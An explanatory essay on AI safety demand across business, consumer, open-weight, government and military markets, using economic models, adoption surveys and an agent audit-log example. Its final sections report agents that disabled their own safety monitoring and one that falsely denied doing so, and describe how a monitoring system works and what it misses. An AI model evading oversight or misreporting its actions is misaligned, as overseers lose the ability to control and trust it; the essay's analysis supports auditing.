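# How demand for AI safety differs across business, consumer, open-weight, government and military markets

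## What it means for a market to demand safety

Demand for AI safety is how much money, speed or capability buyers will give up to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to customers with very different worries. A bank may want a record of every step a system took, while a defence ministry may care most that the system keeps working when a network fails. "Safety" in a sales contract can therefore refer to almost unrelated pieces of engineering, and money spent on one may do nothing for another. So it helps to speak of safety properties, which are any features of an AI system, or of how a developer supplies it, that lower the chance or size of some harm.

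### Five groups of buyers

Economists call a group of buyers with similar needs a market segment. AI developers serve five broad ones.

Businesses buy AI to do their work or to deal with their own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of competing travel agencies that each add a chatbot for customer relations. Consumers buy for themselves, as when a student pays a monthly subscription for a chat assistant. Users of open-weight models download a model's trained parameters and run or alter them as they like. A small software company might download a model for free and spend its money on rented processors and an engineer to adapt it. Civilian governments buy for courts, tax offices and schools. A county, for example, might license a tool that estimates how likely an accused person is to miss a trial date. Militaries buy for operations, and an air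 force might contract for a model that sorts aerial photographs.

The edges blur. A public hospital that runs an open-weight model belongs to two segments at once.

### Who pays, who uses, who gets hurt

When a student asks an AI assistant about a tenancy agreement, the same person pays for the assistant, uses it and suffers if the answer is wrong. In many other purchases, these roles are split. A travel agency pays for its chatbot, but travellers use it, and if it misstates the cancellation terms, the traveller loses money before the agency has to pay a refund or suffers damage to its reputation.

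In the county's purchase, the three roles belong to different people. The county pays, a judge reads the score, and the accused goes to jail if the score is wrong. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield use this case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) and note that bias in such tools is more likely to harm the accused than the purchaser. The roles are also split in the air force's contract, where a ministry pays, an analyst looks at the sorted photographs, and people who live near a wrongly identified building are at risk. The same can happen in the consumer market when a parent pays for a subscription, a teenager uses it to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, and the classmate is harmed.

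A harm or benefit that falls on people outside the sale is an externality. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Drivers want good brakes for their own safety, and paying for them also protects pedestrians. A county may have less reason to demand an accurate risk score, because an error that keeps an innocent person in jail may cost it very little. Facial recognition can be worse still, since the use that harms the public may be the one the buyer wants. Askell and colleagues note that Microsoft called for regulation of the technology, which would require companies to invest in safeguards whose cost the market might not repay.

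Buyers also overlook some harms because they are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such harms as cases where private companies have less reason to invest in prevention. Askell and colleagues give the example of falling trust in online sources, where many companies contribute a little and no court could easily hold any one of them liable. They add that a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so even a perfectly enforced liability rule may not make it give enough weight to a very large disaster.

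### What counts as demand

A manager shows demand for safety by giving something up for it, such as by paying a fifth more for the safer product, waiting three months for it, or accepting a less capable model. Saying in a survey that safety comes first requires no such sacrifice. Survey answers are still some evidence, particularly of what a company might pay for later.

Purchases required by law look just like demand. If a bank pays for independent tests because its supervisor requires them, the payment is evidence of what the supervisor wants and perhaps not of what the bank wants. To separate the two, we need to know what the bank would still buy without the rule, which is often hard to determine. The distinction is also blurred because some laws work by changing what buyers want. A liability rule that makes the travel agency pay for its chatbot's false statements shifts the harm from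 the traveller to the agency, which then has its own reason to pay for a more reliable chatbot. In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents raise safety investment in this way.

Developers also supply safety properties that nobody asked for. Askell and colleagues stress that many of the people who run and staff these companies care how their products affect others. They treat companies as pure profit-seekers only as a sort of worst case. But this safety work depends on the developer's willingness to spend time and money on it. If a rival cuts its own testing to release sooner, a developer that keeps testing may fall behind, and Askell and colleagues argue that this pressure can push every company below the level of safety they would all prefer.

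### Quality that buyers cannot see

Even a buyer who would bear all of a harm will pay to prevent it only if they can tell the safer product from the less safe one. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines what happens when buyers can't tell good products from bad, using the example of used cars, where the owner knows about faults that the buyer doesn't.

Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so a buyer who cannot tell the cars apart will not pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of cars with a quality above 0.75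 withdraw too, the average quality falls to 0.375, and the average car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price up to 2, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer, so trade stops altogether.

Akerlof also described how markets counteract the problem. A guarantee puts the risk on the seller. A brand name lets customers retaliate by no longer buying, and a licence certifies a minimum level of skill or quality.

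AI systems fit the pattern in most respects. Askell and colleagues compare them to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot evaluate, and add that the decisions of neural networks are notoriously hard to explain. Buyers can wait to see which systems fail, but this leaves them and everyone else exposed in the meantime. Unlike the owner of a used car, who knows whether it is a lemon, an AI developer may not know how safe its own system is. A guarantee would still help in that case, because it pays out regardless of what the seller knew, but a duty to disclose helps much less when nobody has measured the system's safety.

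In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested the lemons problem on people choosing between AI systems. Participants did three kinds of task over ten rounds, including spotting fake hotel reviews. They could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. The researchers varied the share of poor systems and how much participants could learn about each system. With no information, participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Buyers in Akerlof's model would have stopped buying when most of the goods were poor, but these participants kept delegating.

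Showing people an accuracy score, which gave them only partial information about a system, helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But another group saw all the relevant information about each system and still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned roughly 20% less than they could have by delegating everything. So information raises the reward for quality, but not to the full value of that quality. The experiment tested accuracy on short tasks, where mistakes show up quickly. A buyer would find it much harder to judge a safeguard against an event that happens once in a million conversations.

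### The buyer on the fence

A. Michael Spence, in a 1975 paper on monopoly and quality, identified a different fault, which remains even when buyers can see quality perfectly. A firm that charges everyone the same price learns from its sales what quality is worth to the marginal buyer, who is just undecided about buying, but not what it is worth to customers who would have bought anyway.

In a hypothetical example, a chat assistant costs $20 a month and has ten subscribers. Nine are casual users who value it at exactly $20. The tenth is a nurse who values it at $60, and would value it at $90 if it reliably flagged uncertain answers. The casual users do not care about this feature. Adding it would cost the developer $10 a month and create $30 of value, but the developer does not build it because it cannot collect any of that value. Raising the price even to $21 would drive away all nine casual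 users.

*Let the Right "One" Win* (Weyl and White, 2014) describes the same distortion in video-game consoles. A console maker considers how much additional games are worth to people who are unsure about buying the console. It cannot profit from the much larger benefit to devoted players, who will buy it regardless. Competition may or may not reduce this distortion. It makes firms pay more attention to customers who might switch to a rival, and those customers may be closer to the average customer than the people who might not buy at all, or further from it.

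The distortion can also favor safety, because a hesitant buyer can have more influence on a developer than a loyal one. If the undecided buyer is a cautious insurance company that will sign only if it gets proper records, the developer has a strong reason to provide them, and customers who never thought about records get them too.

The issue is more acute for software because sellers pay most of the cost of quality once, at the start, and can then make copies almost for free. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) analyses such a seller. The best outcome for society gives everyone the same top-quality version, with quality set where the cost of a further improvement equals its value to the average buyer. A monopolist sells the full version to some buyers and degraded versions to everyone else. It chooses a lower top quality because it considers what an improvement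 is worth to the least keen buyer of the full version, who limits the price it can charge keener buyers. In the paper's model, competition lowers the top quality further, but more buyers get the undegraded version.

### An illustrative model

These ideas fit into a small model. It is illustrative only, and all of its numbers are invented. The payment that a segment offers for a safety property is

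payment = N × H × s × v

where N is the number of customers, H the yearly harm that the property prevents per customer, s the share of that harm which the buyer bears, and v the chance that the buyer can verify the property. Externalities make s small, and Akerlof's problem makes v small. The developer supplies the property if the payments from all segments together exceed its yearly cost, C. Adding the segments up makes sense because, as in Dall’Ara and Sartori's analysis, the developer pays for the work once and can then give it to everybody.

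Take a safeguard that stops an assistant from inventing rules and contract terms, at a cost of $4 million a year.

| | Businesses | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers (N) | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Harm prevented per customer (H) | $10,000 | $50 |
| Share the buyer bears (s) | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of verification (v) | 50% | 10% |
| Payment per customer | $3,000 | $4 |
| Payment from the segment | $3 million | $2 million |

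A business has a higher chance of verification because it can run the assistant on a few thousand old customer queries and count the mistakes. Neither segment would cover the cost of the safeguard alone, but together they offer $5 million, so the developer goes ahead. The safeguard prevents $35 million of harm a year, $25 million of it to consumers and those around them, so the payments equal one seventh of the harm prevented.

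Suppose instead that a safeguard, also costing $4 million, stops the assistant from making sexual images of real people. It prevents the same $50 of harm per consumer subscription, but all of that harm would fall on people who are not subscribers. Consumers would therefore pay nothing for it, however easily they could check that it works. Businesses might pay a little because they fear a scandal. If the safeguard prevents $1,000 of harm per business customer, of which the business bears 5%, and the chance of verification is again 50%, each business would pay $25 and the whole segment $25,000. Buyers would thus offer about a thousandth of the $26 million of harm that the safeguard would prevent.

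The formula overstates the market's demand for safety in at least two ways. Some buyers dislike a safeguard because it slows the product down or blocks requests they consider reasonable, so their payment should be counted as negative. The developer also rarely collects everything that buyers would pay, partly because of Spence's marginal buyer and partly because of bargaining. If the developer in the table captured only half of the $5 million, it would lose $1.5 million a year on the first safeguard and drop it.

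Tsoy treats the bargaining problem formally. One provider sells a model to several competing firms. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, each firm negotiates a fee, the firms add training of their own, and then they compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety data and k the firm's own. The term b measures how much accidents cost, β how quickly more data reduces them, and a what remains after perfect training. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general data suits a firm's task less well than data the firm collects itself. The provider pays nothing when an accident happens. It invests anyway, because a safer model saves the firms money and they will pay a higher fee for it.

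One round of training serves every firm, so the provider's return grows with the number of firms. With enough firms, the provider may invest so much that they add nothing of their own. But it gets only part of the savings, so it may still invest less than would maximise the industry's joint profit. In that case the firms would gain by paying it to invest more, but they can't arrange this because they negotiate separately. Tsoy's results cover everyday errors such as bad advice and toxic language, but not catastrophic risks.

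### Why it matters for choosing safety work

The counterfactual impact of work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. A smaller problem can therefore be the better choice when no buyer pays to solve it. Suppose a researcher or a grant-making foundation develops the safeguard against invented rules, which developers would have built a year later because customers were paying. The work prevents one extra year of harm, or $35 million in the hypothetical figures. The safeguard against sexual images prevents less harm each year, but if no developer would have built it for five years, the same effort prevents $130 million of harm.

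This is a reason to look at demand before choosing a project, but demand alone can't settle the choice. Developers may do too little even when customers pay, as the gap between $5 million and $35 million shows, and a problem without paying customers is not necessarily important or soluble. Some of the most useful work may be to change the terms of the formula. If an independent laboratory published a test that raised consumers' chance of verification from 10% to 50%, their payment for the first safeguard would rise from $2 million to $10 million a year, and developers would have a reason to maintain the safeguard long after the laboratory had turned to other work. The test would not help the people in the images, because only a change in who bears the cost, through liability or regulation, would bring in money to protect them.

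## What companies say keeps them from using AI

The simplest way to find out which safety properties businesses want is to ask what stops them from using AI. The answers seem contradictory. In PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Readiness Gap* (2026), only 11% of executives blamed the technology itself. In AvePoint's *The State of AI* (2025), inaccurate output was the most common answer, at 68.7%. Official statistics show that most firms that don't use AI see no use for it.

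### Firms with no use for AI

Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months, about 63% said AI did not apply to their business, 22% lacked knowledge about it, 22% worried about privacy or security, and 7% mentioned cost (Smith, *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*). Firms could choose several reasons. Firms without plans made up 56.4% of the state's businesses, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, so about one in eight of all businesses in the state gave privacy or security as a reason. The state's AI adoption rates are close to the national ones. The data come from questions the US Census Bureau added to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports about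 117,000 responses nationally, a response rate of around 10%.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys about 157,000 firms with ten or more staff. It reports obstacles only for firms that considered AI and did not adopt it. Those firms made up 11.1% of EU firms in 2025, according to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Among them, 70.3% lacked expertise, 53.6% were unsure of the legal consequences and 52.7% worried about data protection and privacy. The firms worried about privacy were therefore about 6% of all EU firms. AI World reports that 38.4% of the firms that considered AI and did not adopt it found the cost too high. Only 17.8% said AI was not useful to them, presumably because most firms that saw no use for AI never considered it.

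Those firms are few, but they matter to an AI developer because they resemble Spence's undecided buyer, whose wishes a seller has most reason to meet. By contrast, a bakery that sees no use for AI won't buy it, however secure it is.

For its *AI Adoption Research* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone between February and May 2025. It asked all of them which factors prevented them from adopting AI, or had done so in the past. The most common answer was again that the firm had not identified a use (71%), followed by limited skills (60%), unclear regulation (28%), cost (23%) and ethical concerns (22%).

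DSIT then asked how significant each barrier was, and the order changed. Ethical concerns came first, with 80% of the firms that had named them calling them significant. But only 22% of firms had named them, so about 18% of all firms considered ethical concerns a significant barrier, compared with 36% for skills and 44% for the lack of a use for AI.

A newer survey suggests that obstacles of any kind are less common than these numbers imply. In June 2026, 38,637 businesses told ONS, the UK's statistics office, what, if anything, had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. Among firms with ten or more staff, 41% reported no barriers. The most common barriers were lack of expertise and cost, and few firms mentioned regulation. But the survey excludes finance and insurance firms, and DSIT found that finance and property firms were especially likely to call unclear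 regulation a significant barrier.

### Why one survey found 11% and another 68.7%

In February 2026, PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of a payments news site, surveyed 65 technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, many of them manufacturers, retailers and wholesalers. It asked whether their organisation's readiness or the technology's capabilities held AI back more. 71% chose the organisation and 11%, or seven people, chose the technology. Because the sample is so small, the true share who would choose the technology could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 21%, which is still far below 68.7%.

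AvePoint sells software for managing and securing company data. Osterman Research ran its survey of 775 people in finance, government and healthcare, all with responsibility for information management, data security or AI programmes. The 664 whose organisations had slowed the rollout of AI assistants rated six possible reasons, and 68.7% of those 664 called inaccurate output highly or extremely impactful. Data security got 68.5%, a difference of one person. Every reason scored above 61%, including the price of licences. AvePoint's respondents could rate every reason as highly impactful, while those of PYMNTS Intelligence had to choose.

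Much of the remaining gap comes from how the surveys label problems. AvePoint's option for inaccurate output listed outdated data, irrelevant information and hallucinations, where a model makes things up. If an assistant quoted a travel policy that the company had replaced two years earlier, an AvePoint respondent would call this inaccurate output. An executive answering PYMNTS Intelligence might instead blame poor company data, which 63% named as a barrier and which PYMNTS Intelligence counts as a fault of the organisation.

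The distinction matters to AI developers because a more truthful model will not correct errors that come from an outdated travel policy. AvePoint has an interest in blurring it, because its products address data management. Its chief technology officer, John Peluso, writes that consistent inaccuracies are usually a symptom of how a company structures, governs and secures its data. But another of AvePoint's survey questions does separate the two problems, and 32.5% of respondents were extremely concerned about hallucinations and incorrect outputs, compared with 17.3% for irrelevant information. So there is some demand for better models as well as for better-organized data.

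The table sets the main results side by side. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| | Census (North Carolina) | Eurostat | DSIT | AvePoint | PYMNTS Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of | firms with no plans to use AI | firms that considered AI but don't use it | all firms | organisations that slowed their rollout | executives at large companies |
| Wrong outputs | – | – | not an option | 68.7% | 17% (lack of trust in models) |
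| Data privacy or security | 22% | 52.7% | not an option | 68.5% | – |
| Unclear law or regulation | – | 53.6% | 28% | – | – |
| Cost | 7% | 38.4% | 23% | 61.9% | 49% |
| Skills or knowledge | 22% | 70.3% | 60% | – | – |
| No use or unclear return | 63% | 17.8% | 71% | 64.2% (staff see no value) | 9% |

The ranking of obstacles varies between columns, but there is a pattern. Firms far from using AI cite a lack of relevance and knowledge. Firms that have considered using it add law, privacy and cost. Among organisations already giving it to their staff, the top concerns are wrong outputs and data leaks. This makes sense, because a company has to use a system before its mistakes can do harm. Demand for safety may therefore grow as adoption spreads, though surveys of different firms can't prove that any one firm's concerns change in this way.

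A survey's categories can affect its results even when whoever runs it has no product to sell. Deloitte-HKU's *AI Adoption in Enterprise* gave more than 100 executives a few broad categories, and 50% chose organisational and cultural barriers, 39% technical ones and 26% risk and compliance. A legal department that blocks a chatbot for fear of a lawsuit could count as either an organisational barrier or a compliance one.

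DSIT's list of barriers to using AI omitted both wrong outputs and data security. When firms that already used AI answered a similar question about what kept them from using it more widely, only 2% mentioned confidentiality or data protection, apparently without being prompted. Yet in DSIT's 100 longer interviews, data security and accuracy were the most common challenges to using AI safely. One small retailer said AI-written messages had given customers false information and led to refunds.

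### Who answers

Surveys give very different estimates of how many firms use AI. A Federal Reserve (2026) note compares the Census Bureau's figure of 18% for December 2025 with 78% from a survey of US executives a month earlier. Part of the difference is weighting. The 78% figure gives far more weight to firms with more employees, and in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* the same adjustment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%. The rest probably comes from differences in the questions and the respondents. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) notes that the people who fill in the Census form are typically not executives and may not know what the firm uses.

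Surveys of executives are not necessarily more reliable. Yotzov and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether the respondents to paid internet surveys really are executives. One such survey, by the consultancy McKinsey, put AI adoption at 88%. They cite Chandler and Paolacci (2017), who found that impostors can make up more than 80% of a paid online sample meant to include only a specific group. The executive surveys used in *Firm Data on AI* mostly avoid this problem by recruiting people by telephone and not paying them.

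Respondents' jobs also affect which risks they name. AvePoint surveyed people who manage data, which helps explain why they worried about it. In DSIT's interviews, large businesses tended to put data security first, while small ones more often mentioned accuracy. A survey of large companies will therefore overstate how much security matters to the average firm. Developers may still find such a survey more useful than one of average firms, because large companies sign larger contracts.

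Firms with no interest in AI may not take part in surveys about it. In early tests of DSIT's questionnaire, some firms that did not use AI felt the subject was irrelevant to them, so the researchers rewrote the introduction to refer to technology in general. Even then, only 9% of the businesses they phoned completed an interview.

### What worried firms do

If firms worry a lot about safety, they should be willing to give something up for it, perhaps by delaying the use of a helpful tool. In AvePoint's report, 81.3% of organisations postponed AI assistants over data security or data management, by 5.8 months on average. But they kept expanding access, from 25.5% of employees to 40% in a year. They expected to reach 54.6% the following year, even though 75.1% had suffered an AI-related security breach in the past year.

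Most businesses DSIT interviewed said that concerns about trust had neither prevented nor delayed their deployment of AI. But one transport firm tried cameras meant to detect people and moving objects around its trucks, found them unreliable, and did not install them on the rest of its fleet. Another business held off on a new tool to see whether its reliability would improve. The finance, government and healthcare organisations in AvePoint's sample have more confidential data than the average British business, which may explain why delays were so common among them.

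Evidence that companies pay for safety is weaker. Of the organisations in AvePoint's survey that delayed, 55% brought in another company's tools to check AI output for accuracy and compliance with their data policies, and 64.4% of all respondents planned to spend more on such tools. But AvePoint sells similar tools, and respondents may not follow through on their plans. In the UK, 27% of firms using AI told DSIT that they had spent nothing on it in 2024, so they weren't paying developers extra for safety.

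Companies that use AI may be paying their own staff to check its output. In DSIT's survey, 67% of firms using AI applied significant human input or checking to its output, and another 17% applied some. If an employee spends ten minutes checking each AI-written letter, the employer pays for that time, and a more reliable model would reduce it. This checking is a better sign of demand for accuracy than any stated worry, and developers can sell a more reliable model on the time it saves. But the checking is mostly informal. Only a few of the businesses interviewed had a set procedure, and some did not check ChatGPT's answers at all because they saw no need.

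It is harder to tell whether firms leave a supplier over safety. Few are stuck with one, as only 7% of firms in DSIT's sample named dependence on a single vendor as a barrier, and most organisations in AvePoint's sample approve two or three AI tools. Some interviewees told DSIT that they put more trust in widely used systems and big brands, as Akerlof would have expected of buyers who cannot inspect quality. This trust rewards developers for their reputation rather than directly for the safety of their products.

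Managers' worries also don't necessarily stop their staff from using AI. According to AvePoint, the share of employees using AI tools that their employer had not approved rose from 22.6% to 30.2% in a year. In a 2025 survey of 1,200 senior managers for the software vendor ABBYY, reported by CIO Dive, more than a fifth said employees brought in AI tools without involving the IT department. If an approved tool is so locked down that people paste customer records into a private chatbot account instead, the safeguard loses most of its benefit.

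The gap between what companies say and what they do is widest in preparing for AI failures. In UST's *Enterprise AI at scale* (2026), a survey of 510 senior leaders, 70% were extremely concerned about data privacy and consent, but only 28% had a plan for responding to AI failures and 23% did adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. UST sells IT services and gains from making companies feel unprepared, but Forrester's *Three Questions That Will Define AI In 2026* describes a similar pattern among more than 1,400 decision-makers. Security and risk were the top concern for 40%, but moving fast often took priority. Nearly three quarters had written AI policies, most of which covered only basics such as data use and copyright.

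Many of the worried firms may be sincere but seem to believe that they are already safe, and a company that wrongly thinks it has solved a problem will not pay to solve it. In AvePoint's survey, 52.4% of organisations gave their ability to prevent security incidents the highest rating. Of those, 77.2% had experienced an incident in the past year, slightly more than the 75.1% of all organisations that reported an AI-related breach.

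AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, may need stronger controls than other AI, but UST's figures for failure plans and testing cover AI in general. The best evidence of demand for safety in agents is what companies refuse to let them do. Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2, quoted by UST, says that organisations restrict agents, limit their autonomy and send everything through approval steps. This trades capability for safety, but one executive's remark doesn't show how common the practice is. DSIT found that 32% of businesses using or planning to use agents faced significant barriers, compared with 18% for text generation. However, only 194 businesses answered the question about agents, and the barriers could just as easily have been skills or cost as trust.

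### Answers that nobody could choose

DSIT's survey listed nine substantive barriers to using AI, and AvePoint's listed six. Neither list included the risk that a model might pursue goals its developer didn't intend, behave well only while being watched, or help someone else build a weapon or commit fraud. Respondents could report harm to people other than the buyer and seller only as "ethical concerns", which DSIT's interviewees used mainly to mean lost jobs and biased decisions, such as in hiring.

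The wording of the question explains much of this. People asked "what prevents your firm from adopting AI?" will naturally talk about their firm. When DSIT's interviewers asked more openly about risks across industry and society, respondents also mentioned mass job losses, less human contact, too much reliance on AI and a loss of human oversight. The loss of oversight comes closest to what researchers mean by losing control of AI. But these were worries about the world in general, and most businesses did not expect significant job losses in their own industry.

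Pressure from customers could turn such worries into demand for AI safety, because a firm that loses business over harm to others has a reason to prevent it. There has been little such pressure so far. Most of the businesses DSIT interviewed had heard no opinion about AI from customers, clients or suppliers, and the opinions the rest had heard were usually favourable.

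## Auditability and what businesses buy

Companies worried about leaked data and wrong answers can write some of their demands into a contract with an AI developer. Many of those demands concern auditability, the ability to reconstruct what a system did, with which data and on whose authority. Auditability matters most for agents, because they can change a company's records while nobody is watching.

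A wholesaler's agent might delete the wrong supplier from a database. Good security would stop an outsider from using the agent to delete a supplier. Auditability lets the wholesaler find out afterwards that the agent deleted the record, when it did so, and at whose request. Interpretability, an understanding of how the computation inside a model produces its output, might explain why the model mistook one supplier for another. Alignment is the degree to which the model pursues the goals its developers and users intend, including when unobserved. A well-aligned agent could still delete the wrong supplier by mistake, but it would not hide the deletion.

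A company can have one of these without the others. For example, it may have a perfect record of an action that nobody can explain. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), points out that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a specific piece of code, but cannot trace a model's output to particular training data or settings inside the model.

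### What the contract contains

Enterprise contracts usually start with terms about data. Microsoft promises not to train its foundation models, the general models its products are built on, on customer data without explicit consent. A customer could sue if Microsoft broke this promise, but would first have to find out, and customers can't inspect what went into a training run. A promise about training also doesn't cover how long the developer stores the data or who may read it.

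Under the strictest retention terms, called zero data retention, the developer does not keep the content of requests after processing them, so a later break-in at the developer cannot expose it. But this also leaves less evidence for an audit. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents on its models, warns that the reason for a safety alert can be blank when the customer has zero data retention. A company with these terms has to keep its own records if it also wants auditability.

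Access controls determine which people and programs can reach which data. At OpenAI, for instance, a customer's software needs a specific permission to read safety alerts, and it can read only those for its own project. These controls show which accounts could have taken an action. But if five clerks share one account, nobody can tell which of them gave the agent its instructions. An agent with all the necessary permissions can also still misuse them.

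For certifications such as SOC 2, an outside accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report must cover security, and it can also cover confidentiality, privacy and some other subjects. A Type 1 report assesses how the controls are designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months. A buyer can learn from a Type 2 report, for example, whether the developer promptly closes the accounts of staff who leave. The accountants do not test whether the model gives truthful answers or follows instructions.

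ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, deals more directly with AI, setting requirements for how an organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects problems. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has these processes, but two certified developers could sell models with very different error rates. A developer's internal checks have the same limitation. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company has strengthened its pre-release reviews, but a buyer can't infer from this how often any of its products fails. In the formula for what buyers pay, certificates raise the chance of verification a lot for data security but only slightly for model behaviour.

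An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, works like the guarantees Akerlof described. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over the assistants' output, as long as the customers used the built-in filters. This gives Microsoft a reason to prevent copying, and the customer doesn't need to understand how it does so. But the promise wouldn't help the wholesaler with its deleted supplier, because that loss doesn't involve copyright. Software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability for other losses, often to about a year's fees.

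Finally, administrators can limit what agents do. They may let an agent read invoices but not pay them, or require a person to approve each deletion. A test can confirm that the agent can't pay an invoice through the company's payment system, but it can't rule out every indirect route, such as the agent emailing a colleague to ask them to pay. Much of this work falls to the buyer. Microsoft's terms for AI services require customers to put strong technical controls on the decisions and actions of the applications they build, including those that act autonomously. Its internal standard now also has separate chapters on the duties of AI developers and deployers.

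### One deletion in the log

Suppose a clerk asks the wholesaler's agent to remove duplicate supplier records. The log might look like this:

| Time | Step | Entry | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Request | "Remove duplicate suppliers" | Clerk's account |
| 10:03:05 | Tool call | Agent reads 1,900 supplier records | Database |
| 10:07:40 | Tool call | Agent asks to delete 212 records | Agent software |
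| 10:08:05 | Approval | Manager approves the list | Manager's account |
| 10:08:09 | Result | 212 records deleted | Database |
| 10:08:30 | Report | "I removed 212 duplicates" | Model |

A week later, a packaging company complains that the wholesaler has not paid it. The company shares its name with another supplier, and the agent deleted one of the two.

An auditor can quickly establish from the log whose account made the request, which records the agent read, which ones it deleted and who approved the deletions. The timestamps also show that the manager approved 212 deletions in 25 seconds. She almost certainly didn't check them one by one, which suggests that her approval provided little oversight.

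The auditor can confirm from the database only that the 212 records were deleted. The claim that they were duplicates comes from the model and is harder to check, because the auditor needs a backup of the database and some old invoices.

The auditor may also want to know why the agent confused the two companies. If the log includes the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, she may find a line saying that the names match. That line is a useful lead, but it may not reflect what produced the decision. Nadella calls access to this reasoning non-negotiable but also says the reasoning isn't dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make models' written reasoning consistently faithful to how they decide.

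A log is also weak evidence that something did not happen. If the agent copied the supplier list to an outside website, the auditor would see it only if the wholesaler recorded every connection the agent could make. She also can't be sure of reproducing the mistake, because the same model can answer the same request differently, and the developer may have since replaced the model.

Some developers now add their own monitoring. OpenAI has a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as destructive changes or transfers of sensitive data, and checks whether the agent is interpreting its instructions properly. Depending on how a customer's software connects to the model, the system can either block the rest of the conversation or only send an alert. It doesn't cover Chat Completions, a widely used older interface.

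If the system blocks the wholesaler's agent, the wholesaler's software receives an error code. OpenAI tells customers to stop sending further actions, keep the request numbers, tool calls and other records, and have the responsible person compare what the agent did with what they wanted. By then the agent may already have deleted the supplier records, because the system reviews the agent's work as it runs and does not hold up each step. Blocking the agent does not undo the deletion. Requiring approval beforehand can prevent it if the manager reads the list.

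The alerts also provide little record of what happened. The first message contains only an alert number, which the customer's software uses to fetch the details. These include at most a category of concern, with no transcript. One field shows whether OpenAI registered a block, but even "true" does not confirm that the agent stopped. OpenAI states that the alerts are not a complete audit history and that the monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work. The wholesaler therefore depends mainly on its own records to reconstruct events. As a result, much of what businesses spend on auditability goes to their own engineers or to other software companies rather than to the model's developer.

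### When the agent's own account is false

An agent that acts against its instructions and then denies it is a harder test of auditability than the wholesaler's agent, which made an honest mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents weakened the company's own safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user it had not. Both incidents happened in internal coding work, and OpenAI did not consider them its most severe, as Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes.

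Auditability held up in one respect, which is that OpenAI could establish what the agents had done and that one of them had lied about it. OpenAI must therefore have had evidence besides the agents' own reports. An auditor with only the final message to the user would have believed the opposite of the truth. This is the reason to note the source of each log entry, and to trust a database's record of a deletion over a model's description of it.

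It was harder to determine whether the agents had authority. A log could reproduce their instructions word for word, but whether those instructions permitted them to switch off a safeguard is a matter of interpretation. Most people would say they did not, though the agents acted as if they did. A record that names the instruction and the person who gave it can make the act look authorised when nobody intended it.

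The records also left the behaviour unexplained. ABC News reports that OpenAI sees it as a possible case of "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its task, but does not yet have a "satisfying explanation". OpenAI is developing tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring.

An agent that interferes with monitoring can damage auditability more than one that lies, because it affects every later log entry instead of just one. The standard remedy, which companies can buy today, is to keep the log on a separate system that the agent has no permission to change, and to raise an alarm when entries stop arriving. Nadella traces the principle to the 1970s, when security engineers concluded that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. This is harder to achieve when the agent maintains the software that contains the monitor, as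 coding agents often do.

### Agents that can be stopped

Nadella published his essay ten days before OpenAI's disclosure. He proposes that companies treat AI models like insider risks, the term security teams use for employees who could do harm because they already have access. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even without malice. Companies already check powerful employees' identity, limit their privileges and log their activity, and he wants them to do the same for models. He also says that every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read, that no model should verify its own work, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

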